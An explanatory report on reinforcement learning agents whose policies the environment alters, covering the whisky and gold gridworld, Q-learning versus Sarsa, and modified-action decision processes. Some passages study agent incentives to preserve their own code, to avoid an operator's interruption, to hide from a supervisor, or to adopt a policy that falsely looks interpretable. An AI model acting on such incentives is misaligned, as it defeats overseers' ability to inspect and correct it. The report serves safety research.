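# Can a learning agent with no model of its own modification stay robust when the environment changes its policy?

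## How a standard agent is set up, and how an environment can change its policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, or current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action based on what it has observed, and learning means finding a policy that collects a large total reward.

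The theory behind such agents assumes that the policy an agent has settled on will keep choosing its actions. On a real machine, this assumption can fail. A robot can fall and damage its computer, an operator can override its controls, or a bug can let a program overwrite its own settings. Each of these events changes how later actions are produced, and a standard agent has no model of such a change. Whether the agent can still avoid the event, or perform well after it, depends largely on how it computes the value of an action.

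### Values, and two rules for learning them

The usual formal description of the loop is the Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a suite of small test environments from DeepMind. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

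The environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. It loses 1 point with every step and gains 50 points for reaching the goal cell. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps, and then the environment resets.

A Q-value is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state. For an agent three steps from the goal in such a grid, a step towards the goal has a Q-value of 47, since the three steps lose 3 points and reaching the goal earns 50. Bumping into a wall first has a Q-value of 46, and stepping away from the goal has one of 45. These figures hold only if every later step heads straight for the goal. An agent that took the same first step but then wandered at random would collect far less. A Q-value therefore depends on the agent's policy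 as well as on the state and action, and most of what follows depends on which policy that is.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A learning rate α sets how much each experience changes a Q-value estimate. The exploration rate is the share of steps on which the agent acts at random instead of taking the action with the highest Q-value. Without some exploration, the agent might never find a better route.

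Two classic rules estimate Q-values from experience alone, without a model of the environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, present both. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′:

| Rule | Update |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ] |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |

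In both formulas the bracket holds the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one, and the update closes part of that gap. The formulas differ in one term. Q-learning looks at all the actions b open to the agent in the new state and uses the highest Q-value among them. Sarsa uses the Q-value of a′, the action the agent takes next. (The name spells out the sequence: state, action, reward, state, action.)

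An example with invented numbers shows the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. Suppose the old estimate is 30, the reward is −1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 1. In the new state, the best action has a Q-value of 40, but the agent explores and takes an action with a Q-value of 10. Q-learning's target is 39, so it raises the estimate to 34.5. Sarsa's target is 9, so it lowers the estimate to 19.5.

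Q-learning is an off-policy rule, meaning that it learns the value of the best policy regardless of which policy the agent follows. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random moves. Tulane University's *Model-Free Control* slides compare on-policy learning to learning on the job and off-policy learning to looking over someone's shoulder. When exploration is rare, the next action is usually the best one, and the two rules seldom learn very different values. The values differ more when something makes the agent's actual behaviour much worse than its best.

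### The dualistic assumption

In a Markov decision process, actions change the state, and nothing changes the policy. The same holds in more general frameworks. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, write the standard value of an action as

Q^π(h, a) = E[ u + γ V^π(h, a, e) ]

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, e is what the environment sends back, and u is the utility of the result, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. V^π is the value of continuing to follow policy π. The same π appears on both sides of the equation, so the current action is valued on the assumption that π will make every later choice.

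That is harmless if the environment cannot change the policy. Leike and colleagues call the underlying assumption "dualistic": agent and environment are strictly separate, interact only through actions and observations, and cannot access the internals of each other's computing devices. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI is not computable, so it cannot exist inside any of the environments it considers.

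An actual agent is a program running on a computer in the environment, so anything that can tamper with the computer, including the agent's own arm, can change the policy. Everitt and colleagues argue that a physical agent with versatile actuators can usually, in principle, find a way to damage its own internals or reprogram its source code, and that more generally intelligent agents are more likely to find one.

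Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring relaxed the dualistic assumption step by step in four papers. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let an AIXI-like agent modify its own code, which the environment could read but not write to. They then offered the agent what they called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry, the agent is promised more reward than it could get any other way if it gives up the ability to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If it has misread the offer, it ends up with very little, because it can no longer act to repair the mistake.

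*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, also lets the environment rewrite the agent's code. It gives the agent a "delusion box", a device for rewriting the agent's observations, so the agent can give itself full reward at will and has only its code to lose. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only possible replacement program always does the same thing. They argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like an agent whose sole task is to preserve its original code. This result is suggestive, but the set-up is narrow, and they present most of their claims as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems.

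Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, treated the agent's memory as part of the environment, which can modify it, and found that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) described an agent that proposes its own next policy at each step. The environment then returns the policy that will run, which may be different, and the value of the future depends on the returned policy. In the final version, the environment also carries out the agent's computation. Orseau and Ring warned that an agent which does not recognise that something external might alter its memory or computing device "may tend toward highly risky behaviors".

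The formulas define an optimal agent given a full probability distribution over environments, including what those environments do to the agent, but they don't provide an algorithm that anyone can run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a problem that this approach introduces. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the world can reason its way into putting off an important task forever.

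By 2017, researchers had developed theory for agents that modify themselves directly and can predict the consequences. Leike and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly not studied another case, in which the agent triggers a modification through an ordinary action in the environment without knowing beforehand what the action will do to it. This is the situation of a learning agent without a self-model, which is a part that predicts the agent's future actions, including how events may change them.

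### What an alteration can change

A policy alteration is any change, made through the environment, to the process that produces the agent's actions. It is a self-modification if the agent's own actions cause it, deliberately or by accident. Alterations differ in which part of the process they change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate | A flask of whisky in a gridworld raises the rate to 0.9 (Leike and colleagues) | Most moves are random |
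| Executed action | An interruption cell has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends (Leike and colleagues) | The policy still selects moves, but none takes effect |
| Body | A Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer system (Everitt and colleagues) | The hardware may run the policy wrongly or not at all |
| Code or memory | A humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code (Everitt and colleagues) | A different program selects the moves |
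| Goal | A chess agent uses a bug in its text interface to set its utility to a constant 1 (Everitt and colleagues) | Winning no longer scores better than losing |

The intended policy is the behaviour that the agent's policy specifies, and the executed policy is the behaviour that results after any alteration. In the interruption cell, the two differ even though the agent's code is unchanged. After a patch, the old intended policy may no longer exist anywhere in the machine, leaving nothing there for the new behaviour to deviate from.

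The rows overlap. A rock that damages a computer can also corrupt its memory, and Everitt and colleagues note that all such events end in a change to the future policy. This includes a change of goal, which can reproduce any change of policy, because for any policy there is a utility function that gives maximum utility only when the latest action is the one that policy would have chosen. A change of goal also carries a danger that the other rows lack, because an agent that scores the future by whatever goal it will then have would rate switching to an easier goal as an improvement.

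The table doesn't cover tampering with observations. In another DeepMind gridworld, the agent has to water tomatoes, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered. The agent then receives the wrong reward, but its policy still selects its moves as before. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish the subversion of evidence or reward from self-modification.

Not every change in the table should be prevented. Leike and colleagues want the agent to avoid the whisky but to be indifferent to the interruption cell, which represents a human operator's off-switch. A learning rule treats both the same way, as events after which reward tends to fall.

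### Why ordinary learning does not count

Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function from histories to actions, where a history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. Under this definition, they say, Q-learning and Sarsa do not modify their own policies, even though their behaviour changes as they learn. Textbooks often describe a policy instead as a map from states to actions, which does change during learning.

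On that definition, a Q-learning agent follows one fixed rule, which is to run the Q-learning update over the history so far and then pick an action from the resulting values. It may turn right at a junction in its first episode and left in its thousandth because the same rule can produce different actions from different histories. Self-modification replaces the rule. In their model, each action consists of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next move. An agent that keeps naming its present policy is non-modifying, however much it learns.

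Whether an event counts as a self-modification depends partly on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. If a designer wrote "act at random nine times in ten after drinking" into the original rule, drinking would not alter the rule, because that single fixed function would already cover histories that include drinking. The whisky counts as an alteration when the random moves come from outside the rule the agent is learning to improve.

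### Three senses of "representing" a modification

An agent might represent a change to itself in any of three ways.

The most modest is a flag in the state, a part of the observation whose value changes when the agent is altered. The whisky environment provides one as side information. This lets an agent keep separate Q-values for when it is drunk and when it is sober, and act differently in each case. The flag contains no prediction of what the altered agent will do.

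An agent's values can also reflect how it acts after the environment changes its policy, even if no part of the agent describes the change. If random moves follow a certain action and reward drops, a rule that learns from the moves actually made will correctly lower that action's value, though nothing in the agent explains why the value is low.

A self-model is the most demanding of the three. With an accurate one, an agent could evaluate a modification it has never undergone. In principle, Orseau and Ring's embedded agent could predict that humans will update its source code to give it new sensors, and AIXI could not. Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" value functions, which follow whatever policy a modification leaves in place, need such a prediction, while their "ignorant" ones keep assuming the current policy.

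An agent can have one of these without the others. A Q-learning agent may observe the flag and still estimate future reward as if it could go straight to the goal, because its update always assumes it will take the best next action. A Sarsa agent has no self-model, but its learned values reflect the effects of its own erratic behaviour.

This matters because two of the works above seem to disagree but make claims about different agents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that might find a way to self-modify must be able to predict the consequences. Leike and colleagues hold that on-policy rules, which make no such predictions, learn that drinking the whisky leads to poor performance. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorems plans by picking the best action under a given value function. It knows beforehand which policy each action will install, so it never has to learn the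 consequences from experience. The gridworld agent can learn them that way, which gives it a route to safety that the theorems do not examine, as long as it can tolerate the bad outcomes it learns from. Everitt and colleagues name a general ability to learn about such consequences as an important next step.

### Avoidance and recovery

"Robust" also has two meanings here. It can mean avoidance, which is not triggering a harmful alteration, or recovery, which is performing well after one. An agent that always walks around the whisky may be unable to recover if someone forces it to drink, while an agent that drinks at every opportunity may have learned to make good use of the few moves it still controls. Leike and colleagues count avoidance as the desired behaviour in their test, but they provide the flag so that the agent can adapt, which is recovery.

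Whether an agent can avoid an alteration or recover from it depends on the alteration. Self-modifications, as they note, range from benign (a change to code that never runs) to fatal (a crash of the agent's program). After a crash, no agent is left to recover, so only avoidance helps. If the alteration comes from outside and the agent's actions don't affect how likely it is, the agent can't avoid it and can only try to recover.

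An agent without a self-model has to learn to avoid an alteration by experiencing it, or something similar enough to generalise from, so it must normally suffer the harm first. This matters little in a gridworld, where the agent can start again. Leike and colleagues trained each of their agents for a million steps in episodes of at most 100, which gave every agent at least 10,000 fresh starts. A Mars rover can't learn this way if hitting a rock wrecks its computer, because the computer can't be replaced.

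## The whisky and gold experiment

Leike and colleagues built the whisky and gold gridworld to test how a learning agent copes with self-modification. The agent's task is to reach a gold coin, and a flask of whisky stands on the shortest route. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The team trained two versions of one agent that differed only in the learning rule. One learned to drink the whisky, and the other learned to walk around it.

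### The grid and the flask

The open part of the grid is six cells wide and three high. The agent starts in the top row with the whisky flask immediately to its right, and the gold is three cells beyond the flask. The whisky is worth 5 points, but only the first time. The gold is worth 50 points and each step −1, as is usual in the suite.

Walking straight through the whisky takes four steps and scores 51 if nothing goes wrong on the way. Walking around it takes six steps and scores 44. Tests in the published code from Leike and colleagues check both totals. If the whisky had no after-effects, drinking it would be better by 7 points, with 5 from the whisky and 2 from the steps saved.

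Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it picks one of the four directions at random on nine steps out of ten. An agent that drinks the whisky and never reaches the gold finishes its 100 steps with a score of −95.

The environment publishes the new rate as a number next to the observation, rather than changing the agent's program directly, and the agent's own code for choosing actions has to read and apply it. The agent can also tell from this number that it has drunk the whisky. As a second sign, the environment fills the top row of the outer wall with whisky symbols, which the agent sees as part of the grid. If a person plays, the environment instead overrides their moves at random.

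Later papers have adapted the test. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses a smaller grid and mixes in the random moves from outside the agent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) use language models as the agent.

Leike and colleagues class the original environment as a robustness problem, which means they score the agent on the same reward it observes. Drinking lowers that reward, so the agent has an incentive to stop. In their specification problems, such as the tomato garden, the observed reward is wrong, so an agent can do badly by maximizing it.

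### One network, two update rules

The agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained to estimate Q-values. Leike and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each. Its input was the grid, including the row of whisky symbols, encoded as a matrix of numbers.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" compares two versions of the Rainbow agent, one trained with a Q-learning update and the other with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version, Rainbow DQN, drank the whisky and scored lower as a result, while Rainbow Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky. Since the rest of the agent stayed the same, the update rule is the obvious explanation.

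The full Rainbow agent would probably have passed, because it normally learns from n-step returns. A one-step update, like those in the previous section, adds one observed reward to an estimate of everything that follows. A three-step update adds up three observed rewards before the estimate. If the agent drinks on the first step, it takes the next two while drunk, when most of its actions are random. The learned value of drinking therefore starts to reflect the harm, even though the estimate at the end still assumes the best next action. Leike and colleagues switched off n-step returns to avoid "partial on-policy behavior", and they note that with three-step returns the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky.

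That remark is a parenthetical comment in their description of the set-up, with no learning curve to support it. Still, it narrows the finding to a failure of one-step Q-learning, and many practical agents that count as off-policy don't learn in that pure form.

The exploration rate was also set differently in this environment. Elsewhere in the suite, Rainbow began with entirely random moves and lowered its exploration rate to 0.01 over 900,000 steps. In the whisky grid, the rate stayed at 0.2 until the agent drank. Leike and colleagues don't explain the choice, but the usual schedule would have confounded the test. For roughly the first 90,000 steps, drinking the whisky would have lowered the agent's exploration rate instead of raising it.

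At an exploration rate of 0.2, even an agent that has learned to walk around the flask will drink by accident in about one episode in ten, because its route passes next to the flask twice. "Avoids the whisky" therefore describes what the agent tries to do. The agent also keeps getting new experience of being drunk from these accidents.

The test did not include A2C, the suite's other agent. A2C samples its actions from probabilities it learns, so it has no separate exploration rate for the whisky to raise. Rainbow Sarsa is therefore the only on-policy agent in the comparison, and it is only approximately on-policy. It learns from a store of its latest 10,000 transitions, so some of the actions in its Sarsa updates come from slightly older versions of its policy. This probably matters little here, because random moves don't depend on the version of the policy.

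Leike and colleagues ran each agent with 20 random seeds, but their published curves average only the best 15 runs. They discarded the other five mainly because A2C was unstable. If the Sarsa agent had kept drinking in a few runs, those runs would have been among the lowest-scoring and might have been left out of the average. The contrast between the two rules is clear, but the curves can't show how reliably Sarsa learns to avoid the flask.

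### The same choice in a corridor

The corridor below is a simpler version of the grid, made for this report and small enough to solve by hand. Its numbers come from that calculation, not from the experiment.

The corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0, the whisky is in cell 1 and the gold is in cell 5. Walking straight to the gold takes five steps, and a detour around the whisky takes seven. The rewards are the same as in the original. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has no 100-step limit, and a sober agent never explores.

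The detour is worth 50 − 7 = 43 points. If the whisky had no after-effects, the straight route would be worth 50 + 5 − 5 = 50, so the whisky again appears to add 7 points.

After drinking the whisky, the agent deliberately moves right on one step in ten, on average. On the rest, it picks one of four directions at random, so each has a probability of 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225. In total, it moves right with probability 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325 and left with probability 0.225. The remaining 0.45 covers moves up and down, which hit a wall and leave the agent in place.

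Let d_k be the expected number of steps a drunk agent needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. It always spends one step. With probability 0.325, it has then arrived. With probability 0.45, it is still in cell k and has d_k steps to go. With probability 0.225, it has slipped back to cell k − 1, so it must first return to cell k and then try again. In symbols:

d_k = 1 + 0.45 d_k + 0.225 (d_{k−1} + d_k)

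Solving for d_k gives:

d_k = (1 + 0.225 d_{k−1}) ÷ 0.325

In cell 0, a move to the left hits the end wall, so d_0 is simply 1 ÷ 0.325, or 3.08. The other values follow one after another:

| From cell | To cell | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.68 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.70 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.41 |

The walk from the whisky in cell 1 to the gold takes the sum of the last four rows, which is about 28 steps. A sober agent would need 4. (The step limit would cut short only about one such walk in a hundred, so ignoring it changes little.)

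Drinking is therefore worth −1 + 5 − 28 + 50 = 26. The detour is worth 43, so an agent that drinks earns 17 fewer points per episode.

Q-learning gives drinking a value of 50. The calculation works back from the gold. In cell 4, a step to the right is worth 49, because the agent loses 1 point and gains 50. In cell 3, the best action is worth 48, since the update adds the reward of −1 to the highest value in cell 4. The best actions in cells 2 and 1 are worth 47 and 46. Drinking then gets a value of −1 + 5 + 46 = 50, as if the agent could walk straight to the gold afterwards.

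Sarsa replaces the highest value in the next cell with the value of the action the agent takes there. Most of those actions are random, and over many episodes their values in cell 1 average 50 − 28 = 22. This gives the correct value for drinking, −1 + 5 + 22 = 26.

The calculation also works for weaker or stronger whisky. If the altered exploration rate is ε, the agent moves right with probability 1 − 0.75ε and left with probability 0.25ε. These probabilities replace 0.325 and 0.225 in the recursion.

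| Exploration rate after drinking | Steps from whisky to gold | True value of drinking | Q-learning's value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 50 | Drink |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 49.0 | 50 | Drink |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 46.1 | 50 | Drink |
| 0.65 | 11.0 | 43.0 | 50 | About equal |
| 0.8 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 50 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 28.0 | 26.0 | 50 | Detour |
| 1 | 56.0 | −2.0 | 50 | Detour |

The detour becomes the better choice once the walk from whisky to gold takes more than 11 steps, which happens at an exploration rate of about 0.65. Below that rate, drinking the whisky is the right decision. Q-learning also makes the right decision there, but only by luck, because its estimate is the same in every row.

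### Why the flag did not save Q-learning

The Q-learning agent could observe that it was drunk, and it had hundreds of thousands of steps to learn how being drunk affected it. More training would not have helped, because its update could not detect any error in its individual estimates.

Suppose the drunk agent is in cell 3 of the corridor and a random move takes it left to cell 2. The reward is −1 and the best action in cell 2 is worth 47, so the target for moving left from cell 3 is 46. A fully trained Q-learning agent already estimates that move at 46, so the update changes nothing. The agent has lost 2 points compared with moving right, but Q-learning counts that loss only in the value of moving left, not in the value of the drink that made the move likely. The same is true of every other random step. Q-learning values the episode at 50 although the average return is 26, and no update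 corrects the difference.

The flag lets the network keep separate values for drunk and sober states, but in the corridor Q-learning learns the same values for both. Cell 2 is worth 47 to a sober agent that walks straight on, and Q-learning also gives it 47 for a drunk agent, because the update rule uses the value of the best available move, which still leads towards the gold.

The flag also couldn't do much for recovery in this test, because a drunk agent in the corridor has no reason to change its behaviour. It controls only one move in ten, and heading right is still the best use of that move. A test of recovery would need an alteration that calls for different behaviour afterwards, such as swapping the left and right controls.

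### What Sarsa needed instead of a self-model

Rainbow Sarsa avoided the whisky without a self-model. It needed only a record of the actions it had taken and an update that used them.

The flag helped this version because drunk and sober agents cross many of the same cells in the full grid. Without it, Sarsa would blend the two kinds of experience and undervalue the cells on the detour, which a sober agent crosses without trouble.

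Sarsa also takes time to learn to avoid the whisky, and the agent may well keep drinking until it does. Each one-step update passes information back by only one step, so low values first appear in the cells where the drunk agent wanders and affect the decision to drink only after repeated visits.

Sarsa learns to avoid the whisky only when drinking it lowers the total reward. In the corridor, drinking is worth 21 points plus the whisky's own reward. With a reward of 5 points the total is 26, which is less than the detour is worth. If the whisky gave more than 22 points, a well-trained Sarsa agent would drink it and accept 28 steps of mostly random movement. That would be the right choice in a robustness problem, where reward is the standard. But nothing in Sarsa's learning rule protects the agent's policy for its own sake, so a designer who wants an alteration never to happen can't rely on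 Sarsa to rule it out. Q-learning's break-even point is −2, so it would drink even if the whisky took away a point.

Leike and colleagues ask whether anyone can design an off-policy rule that is as robust to limited self-modification as on-policy rules are. They present the on-policy advantage as general, arguing that on-policy rules adapt to deficiencies in their own policy. The argument is sound for the kind of deficiency in this grid, where the agent survives, keeps learning and later faces the same choice while sober.

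### How far the result reaches

The experiment tests one kind of alteration, at one strength, on one grid with 18 open cells. Leike and colleagues describe it as "a simple and limited setting". They offer their gridworlds as minimal checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in such an easy case is unlikely to behave safely in a hard one. The failure of one-step Q-learning is therefore more informative than Sarsa's success. As they note, test suites in general can reveal that a problem exists but can't prove that none does.

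Sarsa succeeds largely because the whisky disturbs the agent's choice of actions but not its memory or learning rule, so the agent can still record how badly the episode went. The reset at the end of each episode then restores the old exploration rate, and the agent next encounters the whisky with a better estimate of the value of drinking it.

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, removes the reset. In its ten-by-ten grid, reaching the goal earns 1 point and returns the agent to its starting cell, but one sip of whisky permanently sets the exploration rate to 0.9. Miles compared ordinary Q-learning with his own algorithm, which has a copy of the agent try each alteration and adopts the alteration only if the copy earns more. The copying agent generally did well over 20,000 steps, although in one run the copy drank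 the whisky and happened to score higher, so the original drank it too. Unlike the ordinary Q-learning agent, the copying agent could create and delete copies and had sensors that marked which neighbouring cells would modify it.

Miles did not test Sarsa, so his results don't show how an on-policy agent would do with whisky whose effects are permanent. It would probably do poorly. A first drink could teach Sarsa that drinking lowers its return, but by then the agent would be permanently drunk and would never again encounter the flask while sober.

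Miles also added other substances to the grid, including "java", which lowers the exploration rate to 0.05. He reports that ordinary Q-learning learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. This is surprising, because the Q-learning update doesn't depend on how often the agent will explore. A simpler possibility is that an agent moving at random eventually stumbles on the java and then, because it explores less, follows its usual route to the goal, which may not pass the whisky. The total reward that Miles plots doesn't show whether this happened or the agent learned about the two drinks.

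"Soap" wipes the agent's table of Q-values, and ordinary Q-learning earned little reward when the grid contained it. The copying agent learned to avoid the soap because the soap wiped only the copy's memory. A Sarsa agent that wiped its own table would lose the estimates that might have led it to avoid the soap next time. Learning from the actions taken can handle a change to those actions, but not one that also destroys what the agent has learned.

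## Which learning rules take an altered policy into account

Whether a learning rule takes an altered policy into account depends on which action it uses to value the next step. Some rules use an action that the agent's policy would pick, and others use the action that the environment executes. An on-policy rule can do either. Leike and colleagues suggested that Sarsa avoided the whisky because it is on-policy, but four years later Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation does not hold in general.

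### A decision process with an altered policy

Langlois and Everitt add one function to the Markov decision process and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). It has six parts:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

S, A, R and γ are the states, actions, rewards and discount factor as before, and P_S gives the probability of each next state. The new part, the action-selection function P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π.

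The intended policy is π itself, and the executed policy follows from it:

π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

In an ordinary Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s) is simply π(a | s), so the two policies are the same. With whisky that randomises nine moves in ten, they are the same only while the agent is sober. After a drink, the chance of each of the four moves is

P_A(a | π, s) = 0.1 π(a | s) + 0.225

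The function takes the whole policy as its input, so the environment can respond to what the agent would do in another state. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who tries to interpret the inner activity of a policy network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. They also list faulty actuators, exploration noise, physical damage and the compression of a policy to fit a small computer.

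In the model, P_A can change what the agent does, but the learning rule keeps running as designed. After each step, the agent observes which action the environment executed and updates that action's value. The model therefore doesn't cover Miles's soap, which wipes the agent's Q-values, or a patch that replaces the learning program.

The best policy for a MAMDP is the intended policy that earns the most reward after P_A alters it. An ordinary Markov decision process has several equivalent definitions of the best policy, and different algorithms rely on different ones. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions can disagree when the policy is altered.

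### Scoring whole policies

The most direct objective is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π = arg max E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π ]

An agent can pursue this objective by trying different policies and comparing their total rewards. It doesn't need to know which actions the environment changed, because the totals already include the effects of those changes. Langlois and Everitt state in Proposition 1 of their paper that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the MAMDP. In the corridor from the previous section, the objective favours the detour, which earns 43 points on average, over drinking, which earns 26.

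Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms maximise reward directly. Langlois and Everitt tested an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES, which samples candidate policies, runs them and shifts its search towards those that score best. The method needs a lot of data because it doesn't use information about which step in an episode earned the reward. It also searches locally, so it can get stuck on a policy that scores better than similar policies but isn't the best overall. Langlois and Everitt describe direct reward maximisation as relatively rare in reinforcement learning, since ignoring the structure of a problem makes the problem much harder to solve.

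### Two rules that leave the alteration out

Q-learning pursues a different objective, called Bellman optimality. It requires two equations to hold together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

π(s) = arg max_a Q(s, a)

The expectation E averages over the next state s′, which P_S determines. P_A appears in neither equation, so the equations and their solution are the same as for the same environment without any alteration. This is Proposition 2, which has a one-sentence proof and which Langlois and Everitt call one of their more significant results.

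Proposition 2 explains why Q-learning assigned drinking a value of 50 in the corridor no matter how strong the whisky was, even though the agent trained on its drunken moves.

Sarsa relies on the value equation for a given policy, which in an ordinary Markov decision process averages over the next action a′ that the policy takes. In a MAMDP, "the next action" is ambiguous, and Langlois and Everitt define one version of Sarsa for each reading.

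Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the intended policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(s′)

After each step, the agent samples an action from its own policy in the new state and uses that action's value in the update. The environment may then execute a different action. The agent's policy must also be greedy, meaning it picks the action with the highest Q-value.

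P_A is missing from these equations too. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values is optimal. Proposition 3 uses this theorem to show that Virtual Sarsa's objective has the same solution as Q-learning's. In the corridor, Virtual Sarsa also assigns drinking a value of 50, because a drunk agent still intends to move right, although the environment usually prevents the move.

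### A rule that includes later alterations

Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment executes next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from P_A(· | π, s′)

Drawing an action from P_A is the same as drawing it from the executed policy, so this is the ordinary value equation with π̇ in place of π. For any fixed intended policy, the equation gives the true values in the altered environment (Proposition 4). Q(s, a) is the expected return if the environment executes a now and continues to alter the policy afterwards. This return is 26 for drinking in the corridor.

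Empirical Sarsa estimates what each action is worth if the environment executes it now. It then picks the action with the highest value, as if the environment were certain to carry out its choice. It therefore allows for alterations at every later step but not at the current one.

An extra experiment in the appendix to Langlois and Everitt's paper isolates this gap. In a one-step episode, the agent chooses among three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment alters the choice by giving each arm a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the arm's probability under the agent's policy, so arms that the policy makes unlikely become more likely. Empirical Sarsa, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa all learned to choose the first arm with certainty. The formula then gives that arm a chance of only about 2% and splits the rest evenly between the other two, for an average reward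 of −0.46. Empirical Sarsa had no later alteration to take into account because the episode has only one step. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst arm and averaged a reward of 0.55.

| Rule | Next action used in the update | What the values assume | Value of drinking in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | No alteration | 50 |
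| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the intended policy | No alteration | 50 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the environment executes | Alteration at every later step | 26 |
| Evolution strategy | None, since it scores whole episodes | Alteration at every step | 26 |

Langlois and Everitt also classify the objectives by the incentives they create. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to steer towards states where the environment interferes less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to avoid interference at the current step, for instance by choosing a policy that falsely looks interpretable. Reward maximisation creates both, Empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither.

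Langlois and Everitt derive this classification from influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. *Discovering Agents* (2022) casts doubt on that method because different readings of one diagram can lead to different conclusions. It lists their paper among the method's applications and redraws their diagram, since the original could suggest that the agent observes the alteration before it acts. This criticism does not apply to the four propositions because they follow from the equations alone.

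### When the rules converge

The propositions describe solutions that a learning agent might never reach. Langlois and Everitt therefore prove convergence theorems for agents that store a separate Q-value for every state-action pair, but not for agents that use neural networks.

The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For both versions of Sarsa, exploration must also fade so that the policy becomes greedy. Empirical Sarsa needs its two equations to have a joint solution, which some environments rule out.

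Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge with probability 1 to the optimal values of the unaltered problem, and Empirical Sarsa converges to a solution of its own equations. The most demanding condition for these results is that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

In an ordinary environment, occasional random moves are usually enough to keep the agent visiting every state-action pair. They may not be enough in a MAMDP, where a pair counts as visited only if the environment executes the action. If a constraint always blocks some action, the agent never observes its result, and the estimate for that action stays at its starting value. The theorem that Q-learning ignores alterations then doesn't apply. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) extends convergence proofs for Q-learning and actor-critic methods to environments with a safety filter,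 under a similar assumption that the executed policy still provides the necessary coverage.

For a self-modification, the condition means that the agent must undergo the alteration repeatedly and return to its unaltered state each time. The theorems therefore give no guarantee when the alteration is permanent.

The general theorem behind these results is also too strong. It states that a solution is unique whenever one exists, but a small counterexample disproves this. Suppose an agent can take 1 point and stop, or enter a room where one action earns 2 points and the other earns nothing. The environment executes the 2-point action if the agent's policy is to enter the room, and the other action if its policy is to stop. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering is worth 1.8 to an agent whose policy is to enter and 0 to one whose policy is to stop. Both policies therefore satisfy Empirical Sarsa's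 equations, and an agent could settle on the worse one.

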